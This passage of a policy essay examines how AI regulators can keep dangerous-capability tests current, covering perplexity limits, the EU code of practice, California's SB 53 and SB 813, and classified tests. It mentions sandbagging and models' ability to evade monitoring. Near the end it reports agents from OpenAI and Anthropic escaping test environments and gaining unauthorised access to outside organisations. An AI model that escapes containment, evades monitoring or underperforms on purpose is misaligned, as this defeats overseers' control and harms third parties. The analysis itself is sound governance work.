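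The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and that there is evidence faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, companies could obey the limit and still build models more dangerous than they would have built without it. Lorica reports a related warning from Anthropic that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models.

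Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since a careless version of the limit would bind it before OpenAI. But people with no such interest raised the first two objections before Kaplan did, and the loss figures support the first. His third depends more on Anthropic's own experience, which outsiders cannot check. None of the three refutes Pachocki's full proposal, because he suggested combining perplexity with unspecified "other measurements".

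Kaplan wants to track three more things: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are more relevant than perplexity to the dangers that worry both companies, but harder to turn into a limit. Perplexity can be measured precisely, while measuring overall capability requires a supply of benchmarks that models have not yet mastered. METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic was too imprecise to show whether the company had crossed its own threshold.

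Perplexity may be more useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look, which legislators have so far decided by training compute. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that some of these models advanced the frontier. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶, so their rules could miss some of the models they were meant to cover. Perplexity falls when a developer trains more efficiently, even if the compute stays the same, and a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers it much better than compute alone for that reason. It would still miss a model like o3, whose gains came after pretraining, so a coverage rule would also need a test of the finished model.

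## What are the gains and risks of requiring only a testing process?

A shared limit on perplexity would require every company to accept one measure. A process rule avoids this because each developer chooses its own tests and must defend its choice. The most detailed example is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, with a statement by the experts who chaired the work. Companies sign the code voluntarily to meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk.

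### What the code requires

Measure 3.2 of the code requires developers to run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations for each systemic risk. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and large-scale manipulation of people. The code doesn't specify a test for any of them. It gives examples of methods, such as question sets, red-teaming and uplift trials, and requires some open-ended testing for unexpected abilities.

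The code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond "best practice", the method AI providers accept as best at the time. A developer may use a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

The quality requirements for evaluations in Appendix 3 address most of the ways a test can fail. Results must have internal validity, meaning they are accurate under the conditions of the test. A contaminated test lacks this, and the code mentions canary strings as one precaution. Results must also have external validity, meaning they fairly indicate how the model behaves outside the test. A test that misses a new capability profile does not meet this requirement. A saturated test might be accurate and reproducible, giving the same 100% every time, but a developer would struggle to call it state of the art.

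The rules on elicitation are stricter than many companies' past practice. Developers must try to draw out a model's full abilities and reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation skills of the attackers they worry about, and the tools and supporting software that customers are likely to use. A developer whose customers could use something like the adapted ARC-AGI-3 setup could not rely only on scores from the standard one.

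The code also requires evaluators to have relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years' work in the field, and enough computing power and access to the model. It suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The laboratory trial with 153 novices took about twice as long, not counting the time to design it and analyse the results.

Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. A developer can go without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is reasonable while few organisations can do the work. But it could become routine if developers offered terms that good evaluators would not accept, so the AI Office would need to check how each developer searched.

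Under Measure 4.1, the developer defines its own risk tiers, which resemble the capability thresholds in company policies. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. OpenAI's policy has only two levels, and the company has placed both Astra models at the higher one in cybersecurity, so tiers based on that policy would now need a third. The developer must also estimate when it will reach the next tier, which could give a regulator time to prepare a harder test.

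The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. If it is not, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model, or keep it off the market. The developer must send the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on sale, but does not need the office's approval. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 working days later, with an interim version in the meantime.

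Measure 7.6 deals most directly with obsolete tests. A developer must update its report if it has reason to think something has seriously undermined its case for safety. The measure's examples include new tools, more computing time per answer, better evaluation methods, and developments that weaken the external validity of earlier tests. A model might therefore need a new assessment even if the developer has not retrained it.

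For its most capable models, a developer must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. It can also skip the update if the model counts as "similarly safe", which is a more troubling exception. The six-month deadline will probably matter most for slower developers, because OpenAI has recently released new leading models about every two months, and each needs its own report.

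### Two models at 100%

The code reduces the duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the reference model. Under one of several conditions in Appendix 2.2, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks of both general ability and abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.

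This condition stops working when the reference model reaches the top of the scale. Suppose a test has a maximum score of 100, and let *a* and *b* be the scores that the reference model and the new model would get if the scale continued upwards. The condition is

min(b, 100) ≤ min(a, 100).

If *a* is 100 or more, the right-hand side is 100 and the left-hand side cannot exceed it. The new model meets the condition whether *b* is 90, 105 or 500.

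Real models that score 100% on the same test can still differ in ways that matter. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, but the newer model took about a third as long. Astra also scored 100% on the original ExploitBench, so no later model could score higher. It scored 39% on the rebuilt version, so a more dangerous model could score much higher there.

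The condition weakens even before the reference model has a perfect score. On a test with 200 questions, scores of 97% and 99% differ by only about 1.4 standard errors. A developer could argue that the gap was measurement error, even though the newer model made a third as many mistakes.

The other conditions are meant to catch such cases. The benchmarks must be state of the art, and the developer must run them to the standard of Measure 3.2. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference between the models that could materially increase the risk. It must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information, and explain to the AI Office how the model meets the conditions.

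A developer that knew its new model was much better at hacking could not honestly use the exemption, whatever the test scores. The danger is that the developer might not know, because quick tests that are all saturated will not reveal the improvement, and the exemption removes some of the outside scrutiny that might reveal it. The table lists the duties that the exemption waives.

| Duty for other models | For a "similarly safe" model |
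|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluation before release | Not required |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Not required |
| Updated report every six months, for the most capable models | Required only if something undermines the case for safety |
| Published summary of the report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The developer still has to do its own risk assessment and send the AI Office a report, though it can reuse earlier work that still applies. Skipping outside testing makes sense for a small update or a cheaper version of an older model, where a full round would take up scarce evaluators for little benefit. The AI Office could keep that advantage and close most of the gap by accepting a benchmark for comparing a new model with the reference model only if the reference model scores well below the maximum, so that a more capable model has room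 to score higher.

A developer can choose a reference model that has been through the full process, or one that was on the market before the code appeared, provided it knows the model well and has no other reason to think the risk unacceptable. Models from early 2025 can therefore qualify without being assessed under the code. They include OpenAI's o3, which had already outscored virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

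The code also does not clearly prevent a "similarly safe" model from becoming the reference for the next one. If each of six successive models was 5% more dangerous than the one before, the last would be 34% more dangerous than the original, although each step might look minor. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the duties it skipped.

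### When developers could not rule out danger

The best evidence for process rules is that developers have adopted stronger safeguards when their test results became inconclusive. Anthropic adopted them for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's lower biological threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that could use a browser and other tools, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 OpenAI also rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity as a precaution.

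A precautionary rule can keep safeguards in place after a test becomes saturated. When the invented biological test described earlier was new, a pass raised the estimated probability of danger from 20% to about 70%, and a fail lowered it to about 1.4%. After saturation, a pass raised it only to 20.2%. Suppose one rule requires safeguards unless the probability of danger is below 5%, and another requires them only if it is above 50%. While the test works, both rules give the right result, requiring safeguards for models that pass but not for models that fail. Once the test is saturated, the precautionary rule still requires safeguards for any model that passes, while the other rule requires none.

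Precaution gives much less protection against a change in capability profile. When 40% of dangerous models fail the test, the true probability that a model that fails is dangerous is 10%, but a developer that has not noticed the change will still calculate 1.4%. It will conclude that it has ruled out the danger and will not add safeguards.

A fixed limit might have triggered safeguards sooner in 2025. If a law had required safeguards for any model that beat the average virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test, it would have covered o3 in April, three months before OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent as High. It is unclear whether the delay mattered, because the laboratory trial that summer was too small to determine how much models helped novices.

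These decisions are also only indirect evidence of how a legal requirement would work. Anthropic and OpenAI made the 2025 decisions under their own policies, before the AI Act's duties for these models began to apply, and OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex before the Commission could enforce those duties. The decisions show that a flexible process can lead to caution, but not that companies less interested in safety would use it the same way.

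Companies may also be more cautious when caution disrupts their business less. Filters on biological questions inconvenience few customers, while a pause in development is far more disruptive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 based on its staff survey, although Barnett thought the original policy probably required a pause. OpenAI, however, did accept some disruption when it paused part of its internal work on Astra.

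### Developers choose the tests and the thresholds

Under the code, the same company builds the model, chooses the tests, defines the tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) object to this concentration of roles in AI policy generally. Companies use evaluations both to advertise their products and to offer governments a form of oversight.

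Abdu and Jacobs argue that policymakers often treat dangerous-capability evaluations as if they were technical standards. Subject experts normally agree on a standard, and a recognised body approves it. An evaluation can look just as technical without either. When a company measures biological risk with its own test, authority moves from regulators and public health specialists to the company's AI researchers.

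The code's definition of best practice refers to what AI providers accept, so the providers partly set the baseline against which the AI Office will judge them. If they all kept using a weak test, that test could remain best practice. The requirement to go beyond best practice helps, but the AI Office then has to identify the better method itself.

Giving developers this freedom is practical because they know their models best and can replace a bad test quickly. Anthropic dropped uninformative automated tests for the lower biological threshold, going from a wide range to three in little more than a year, and no legislature had to amend anything. But the same freedom also let Anthropic redefine its higher biological threshold.

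The code allows such changes but makes them easier to see. A developer that changes its framework must record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five working days. This is weaker protection than a fixed threshold set outside the company, but it should still discourage a company from lowering its standards just before a release, as long as someone at the AI Office reads the record and asks about it.

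### Reports that do not explain their conclusions

A process rule depends on reports that let a regulator follow the reasoning from results to decision. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks companies' safety practices, examined what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about biology, cybersecurity and AI research. He found that the reports of early 2025 mostly did not let a reader follow that reasoning.

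OpenAI reported four biological tests for o3. It described one as reaching saturation, and o3 matched or beat experts on the other three. OpenAI still judged o3 to be below its High threshold, without explaining why or stating what result would have led to a High rating. When it rated ChatGPT Agent High three months later, outsiders had no published standard that explained why the ratings differed.

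Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in biology and related fields, but it published the results of six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human scores. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 without the stronger safeguards because it judged Sonnet 4 to be below the thresholds of concern. Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but that did not show it was safe. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic mostly did not explain what its thresholds meant or which tests the decision depended on.

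One of his examples concerns a saturated test. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic called its version of LAB-Bench saturated and said it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. In its report on Claude 4, Anthropic did not repeat the warning and said only that the models were below the threshold. A reader who saw only the later report could have taken the result as reassurance.

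He also found signs of weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, METR had obtained a score of 0.51 from an earlier version of Claude Sonnet, while Anthropic obtained 0.21 from the same model and 0.24 from its successor. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

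Stein-Perlman admits that he picked these examples because they were bad, so they do not show how common poor elicitation was. His complaint about missing explanations is stronger, because it applies to all three companies. A commenter on his post defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that models did much worse in real use than on tests because they lacked long-term memory and could not learn continuously. The later laboratory trial partly supports this defence, at least for novices. But if that was the companies' reasoning, they could have said so in their reports.

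The code requires most of what was missing. Under Measures 7.2 and 7.3, a developer must justify in detail why the risk is acceptable and describe the conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. It must provide all relevant results, explain how it elicited the model's abilities, and compare the model's scores with human scores where possible. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples could reveal a grader that rejects good answers or a model that stopped early, but they would often miss a rare fault. If a fault affected 5% of runs, five random samples would include an example only 23% of the time.

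Developers send the full reports to the AI Office. They publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Outsiders like Stein-Perlman may therefore still be unable to check the reasoning, even if the regulator can.

### Can a test predict what a model will do?

A more basic objection is that a careful process cannot make up for a lack of scientific understanding. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar et al., 2025) examined AI rules including the EU AI Act and the 2023 US executive order. It found that legislators set procedures in detail but stayed vague about how to measure safety. It argues that they assume someone will eventually create a scientific test to fill the gap.

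They contrast this with car safety. Force equals mass times acceleration, so if a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, engineers can infer that it will also protect them in a similar crash at 30 km/h. One test covers many future accidents because a causal theory connects them. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a large model produces its answers.

Stanovsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. In their imaginary test, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and no safe request does. A model could score perfectly by refusing whenever it saw that word, then answer a dangerous request that lacked it. Adding more questions would not guarantee safety, because the model might have found another pattern that the testers had not noticed.

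METR's results show that tests of dangerous capability have a similar weakness. A model that can do a four-hour task may still fail a one-hour task, whereas a car that survives a fast crash should survive a slower one. Even among tasks of similar length, GPT-5 always solved some and always failed others. If a model fails a few tasks, a regulator cannot safely infer that it would fail others of the same length.

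The objection is weaker when a test shows that a model can do something. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every run, and AISI did not need a theory of neural networks to conclude that the model could attack that kind of computer network. Regulators do need to generalise beyond the test results when they rule out a danger or rely on a model's refusals to keep it safe. Since companies have used tests mainly to rule out danger, the objection still applies to much current practice.

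The paper probably goes too far in treating the lack of a causal theory as decisive. Doctors use some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials on suitable patients show what usually happens. An uplift trial can provide similar evidence about novices. Such evidence is harder to get about attackers, because they choose the method that works best for them and are not a random sample of users.

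Stanovsky and colleagues propose that regulators focus on how people use AI. A human would have to oversee and take responsibility for high-risk uses, while products for lower-risk uses would carry warning labels. This fits their main concern, a model that malfunctions in a hospital or at a border. The proposal does little about misuse, because a person using a model to make a weapon is already overseeing the model and would ignore a warning label.

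### Enforcing "state of the art"

A regulator can easily enforce a "state of the art" requirement in extreme cases. A developer that relied only on WMDP and Cybench in December 2026 would have no serious defence, because leading models had long since mastered both. Most cases will be less clear. For example, one developer might use a new test that few people have checked, while another uses an older test with known limits, and experts could reasonably disagree about which is better.

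The Commission is the only body that can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". If these do not resolve its concerns, it can use formal powers that took effect on 2 August 2026 to demand information, require a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model restricted or withdrawn.

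The EU AI Office's power to test models directly is the most useful answer to the vagueness of "state of the art". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can evaluate a model if a provider's information is insufficient or if the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint experts from the panel and demand access to the model, including its source code. The office could run a better test and show what the developer had missed, instead of arguing that the developer's test was out of date.

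That takes people who can build and run such tests. In their statement of July 2025, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the drafting group wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They said that urgent deadlines left nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They also recommended updating the code regularly, for example every two years. Updates at that interval would be far too slow for a code that listed specific tests, but may be enough for one that doesn't.

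The Commission has since gained more scientific support. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Scientific Panel has 60 members, and the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. Advisers can help judge a developer's methods, but they do not replace permanent testers, who may need months to build one test as hard as Zero Energy.

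Fines alone may not be enough to make developers careful. For example, a company with annual sales of €20 billion might be able to release a model a month earlier by doing weaker tests. The maximum fine, 3% of annual sales, would be €600 million. If the company thought it had a 10% chance of paying that, the expected cost would be €60 million. A month's delay would cost more, about €83 million, if it lost the company 5% of one month's sales. A vague standard weakens the deterrent further because it makes a breach harder for the Commission to prove. The threat of having to withdraw a leading model would probably be a stronger deterrent than a fine.

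The first major cases concern incidents during testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

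According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission was preparing formal investigations by 6 December and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the Act may not cover models that escape from a test, since it exempts research. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

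The answer matters for every process rule on dangerous capabilities, because realistic tests of hacking or autonomy can cause the harm they are meant to measure. Signatories of the code agree to isolate their models to prevent escape and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. These promises are much more specific than "state of the art", so it should be easier to prove that a signatory has broken them. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities it exempts.

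### California's version

California's SB 53 relies even more on developers, since it requires large ones to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the law for providing no systematic way to check compliance, which would leave enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The group was arguing against making SB 53 the national standard, so it had reason to stress the law's weaknesses, but a developer's use of a poor test is hard to detect from outside.

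*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. It argues that regulating early may entrench a bad policy, while regulating late may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence policymakers lack. Companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims.

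The Carnegie report also concludes that California still has to strengthen the organisations and methods it needs for that checking, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that could fully automate AI research. Singer and colleagues consider SB 53 a critical first step. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, though the report's call for stronger outside checks does not obviously favour either company.

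The two assessments are compatible because a law can give officials a role in verification before the state has enough skilled people to carry it out. This shortage matters more as similar laws spread, and Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 has already inspired frameworks in New York and Illinois.

Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks can also bring named tests back into the law. If a developer's framework under SB 53 defines a threshold as a benchmark score, as xAI's policy does, that score becomes a commitment the state can enforce. The developer could comply by running the same benchmark long after it became saturated, and a regulator that checked only for compliance would find nothing wrong.

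## Can official tests be kept up to date?

A test that a government chooses can also become obsolete, unless somebody has the authority to replace it in time and the means to build a better one. Several designs fall between a fixed test and an open process. Most come from older kinds of regulation, and most would have to work much faster for AI.

### An aim in the statute and a list at the agency

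A legislature can define the danger in a statute and let an agency choose the tests. For example, a hypothetical statute might require safeguards for "any model that could materially help a novice to make a biological weapon" and tell an agency to publish the tests developers must use to determine whether a model meets that definition. Developers would still know which tests to run, and the regulator could still compare their results, but the agency could replace a benchmark without an amendment to the statute.

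*Incorporation by Reference* (Bremer, 2013) recommends a similar division for US regulations in general. Readers should be able to learn the policy from the regulation's own text, with any cited technical document only supporting it. If AI regulations were written this way, developers would still have a legal duty defined in terms of the danger when a cited test became saturated.

The European Commission can add benchmarks to the AI Act, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. Leading models passed each of the older biological tests within about 15 months, so the objection period alone could take up between a fifth and two-fifths of a test's useful life.

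The main weakness is that an agency may not use its power to update the list. The Commission has not yet changed even the Act's compute figure. Any change creates winners and losers, who may lobby or sue, and officials seldom get into trouble for leaving an old test in place. A statute can counter this by requiring the agency to review its list at fixed intervals and publish its reasons for keeping each test. The agency also needs new tests to add, and one as hard as Zero Energy takes months to build.

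### Citing a test as it stood, or as amended

An agency that wants to use someone else's test would usually cite it in a rule. Bremer (2022), in a teaching guide for US law faculty, calls this "incorporation by reference". The rule identifies a document published elsewhere without reprinting it, and the document becomes binding law. It is often a standard that an industry group or another private organisation wrote for its own purposes.

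A law's reference to a test can be static or dynamic. A static reference adopts the test as it stood on a certain date, such as "the National Virology Test, 2026 edition". A dynamic reference adopts it "as amended from time to time", so the legal requirement changes whenever the test's author publishes a new version.

US federal agencies have to use static references, which cover only the approved edition of a publication (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). To adopt a later edition, an agency must publish a notice of the change, according to the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022). Some state rules have the same restriction. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Section 640.5 Incorporation by Reference* excludes any amendment or edition after the date specified.

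A static reference lets everyone know what the law requires, and officials have had the chance to examine the version they adopted. But any faults in that version stay in the law. If a rule had cited the original edition of MMLU, regulators would have had to keep marking models against its wrong answers even after a corrected edition came out.

A dynamic reference avoids this delay, but critics object that it hands lawmaking to the standard's author. Suppose a law banned the release of any model that scored above 60% on "the current National Virology Test". The test's author could ban more models by adding easy questions, or allow nearly all of them by adding very hard ones. The author would not have to consult the public or give reasons, and might depend on developers for money.

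Larkin's *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (2015) examines the constitutional side of the problem through the Lacey Act, a US law against trading in wildlife and plants taken in breach of foreign law. When another country changes its fishing or logging rules, the scope of an American offence can change without a vote in Congress.

Courts sometimes accept dynamic references. In January 2023 Minnesota's Court of Appeals upheld a state rule that adopted California's vehicle emission standards "as amended". The state agency had said it understood those words to cover only minor housekeeping changes, and the court read them the same way. That reading would probably cover correcting a benchmark's answer key but not replacing a saturated benchmark with a much harder one, which is the change an AI regulator most needs to make quickly.

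As a sensible compromise, the rule could accept the test author's corrections automatically, while the agency adopted any harder edition itself after a few weeks of public comment. An agency official would then be accountable for every change that affected which models were legal.

When a law cites a test, copyright may also restrict who can read it. Bremer describes how Peter Veeck bought a model building code for $72 in 1997 because two small Texas towns had adopted it as law, and then put it on his website. The private organisation that had written the code demanded that he stop infringing its copyright. In 2002 a federal appeals court decided that a model code enters the public domain once a town adopts it as law. Courts have been more protective of copyright in documents that a regulation only cites, such as the American Medical Association's classification of medical procedures.

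Publishing a building code for free mainly reduces the author's sales, but publishing a benchmark can make it useless as a test, because the questions may end up in training data. A regulator could publish the subjects covered, the format, the scoring rule and some sample questions, and keep the rest hidden. Learners taking a driving test similarly know what skills the examiner will check, but not the route.

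### Expiry, refresh and retirement

An expiry date ends a test's legal force on a set day unless the agency renews it. The best argument for expiry dates is that they force a review even when nothing looks wrong. A test that misses a new capability profile can keep producing moderate, well-spread scores, so an agency that waited for odd scores might wait for years.

Expiry is risky because a test lapses if a busy agency or a dispute delays its renewal. Developers may then argue that they no longer have to show anything. A statute can guard against this by keeping the general duty to assess the danger in force and requiring developers to keep existing safeguards until a new test supports removing them.

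With a scheduled refresh, the agency has to bring in a new version at regular intervals. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, make the broader case for this kind of continuing work, arguing that governance should rest on ongoing evaluation grounded in law and not on static benchmarks or short-term tests. How well a schedule works depends on how long each version lasts. If a version stays informative for L months after its makers finish it, takes D months to acquire legal force, and remains the official test for R months, the share of the time in which the official test is informative is

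(L − D) / R,

up to a maximum of 100%. The table assumes a legal delay of three months. It compares a test that lasts 15 months, the longest that any of the older biological tests lasted, with one that lasts nine, which is the estimate given earlier for a cyber test with tasks eight times as long as models could then complete.

| Time between refreshes | If each version lasts 15 months | If each version lasts 9 months |
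|---|---|---|
| One year | 100% | 50% |
| Two years | 50% | 25% |
| Three years | 33% | 17% |

Updating the tests every year would be very fast by the standards of most regulation, but the shorter-lived test would still be uninformative half the time. Cutting the legal delay from three months to one would make it informative 67% of the time instead of 50%.

Updating a test also means that the old legal limit no longer applies to the new scores. If the new questions are harder, a model that scored 60% on the old version might score 25% on the new one. The agency can estimate the equivalent limit by running a group of models on both versions, but only while the old version still distinguishes between models near the limit. If it waits until those models all score 98% on the old version, it will have to determine again what score indicates danger, perhaps with another uplift trial.

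A rule can also specify how to produce the questions. ExploitBench's rebuilt version used software flaws from the previous three months, and a rule could require a new set made in the same way every quarter. This protects well against contamination but does little about saturation, because a model that can exploit any ordinary new flaw will score highly every quarter. The flaws found in one quarter may also be easier to exploit than those found in the next.

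Under the third device, an agency retires a test once leading models pass a set score. Retirement depends on models' progress rather than a fixed date, so the agency doesn't waste effort replacing a test that still works. But the score has to be low enough to leave time to build a replacement. Suppose the best score rises by five percentage points a month, the test stops separating leading models at 95%, and a new test takes five months to build. Work on the new test then has to start when the best score reaches 70%.

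Progress is rarely that steady. On ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in less than two months, and no trigger based on scores would have given five months' warning. It is safer to start building the next test as soon as the current one comes into use, although this is expensive and some replacements will turn out to be unnecessary.

The duties that came with a test should continue after the test is retired. Otherwise, a developer whose model had passed a test for dangerous knowledge would escape those duties as soon as enough of its competitors' models had passed too. The agency can still use a retired test to screen weaker models and send only those that pass to the harder one.

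### Secret tests

Keeping a test secret can make each version last longer. The White House's Executive Order 14409 goes furthest in this direction. It requires several agencies to "develop and maintain" a classified way of measuring cyber ability, so their duty continues after the tests are built.

Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data and makes it harder for a developer to tune a model for the test. If the test is classified, rather than just held out, officials can also base its tasks on what they know about real attackers, or on flaws that nobody has made public, without revealing either to other attackers.

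Outsiders cannot find the mistakes in classified tests, and mistakes in tests are common. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% seemed to reflect the model's ability until its developers noticed that the test's software was discarding the model's reasoning. METR found that a modelling error had inflated some of its time horizons by up to a fifth. If a classified test had a fault like the one that affected GPT-5.6 Sol, an intelligence agency might conclude that a dangerous model was harmless, and nobody outside would know enough to object.

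In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. Without outside validation, she argues, nobody with the relevant expertise can catch errors. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. They work mainly for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

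Liu's proposal would keep the tests secret and still provide a second opinion, which seems a clear improvement. It would do less for public confidence, because the research centres depend on the government much as commercial evaluators depend on developers, and some already work for the agencies whose tests they would check. They might find a software fault readily but be slower to say that a sponsor had set the wrong threshold.

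The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was more favourable to the order as a whole but had related worries. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), Brianna Rosen notes that the order does not make clear which factors will determine whether a model is covered, or how much the government will publish about them. Her colleague Theo Bearman points out that the benchmarking process has no apparent role for independent evaluators. His main worry is that government staff alone may not keep up with the number and speed of new models. He wants access standards that would let qualified outsiders share the work.

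Bearman also warns that 30 days may be too short, because outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. Whether 30 days is enough depends on the kind of test. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than two days, so an agency with a range ready could repeat it many times in a month. A laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices, which ran for eight weeks, would take too long.

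Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests combining classified red-teaming benchmarks with a public measure of computing power or capability. Officials would update the public measure, and developers could use it to tell whether the government would review their models. It would become outdated sooner than the classified benchmarks, but officials would use it only to choose which models to examine more closely, and an error at that stage does less harm than one in the final assessment.

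Officials could also disclose much more about a secret test without revealing its questions, including the number of tasks, the computing time allowed, the date of the last refresh, and whether any model had reached the maximum score. That would be enough for outsiders to notice saturation. When the agency retires a test, it could publish the harmless questions and show the rest to vetted experts, who could check the decisions based on that test. The check would come too late to affect those decisions, but expecting it would give officials a reason to be careful.

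However, keeping a test secret does not stop models from improving. Two models broke into Zero Energy every time without needing leaked questions.

### Licensed outside verifiers

A government can also approve the testers and let them choose the tests. An approved tester can replace a saturated benchmark the same week, without a public notice or an objection period. A dangerous capability is also less likely to get past several testers using different methods than past one official test.

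California passed a law on this, SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. It became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and the procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. The law sets no deadline for designating any.

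An applicant must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider, among other things, whether the applicant has enough technical staff and can manage conflicts of interest. Once designated, a verifier must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report summarising its methods. The agency must review its criteria "regularly" and revise them for new technology, but the text sets no interval.

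Developers do not have to use a verifier, and the law expressly does not require an audit for developing or running an AI system in California. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an earlier audit of that system under an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive.

Earlier versions of the bill were stronger. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records one in which designations lasted three years and then needed renewal. It would also have given developers of models certified by a verifier a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Dropping the presumption was probably for the best, because it could have protected a developer that had passed an outdated test. The three-year term was a greater loss, because it would have given officials a regular occasion to check whether a verifier's methods still worked.

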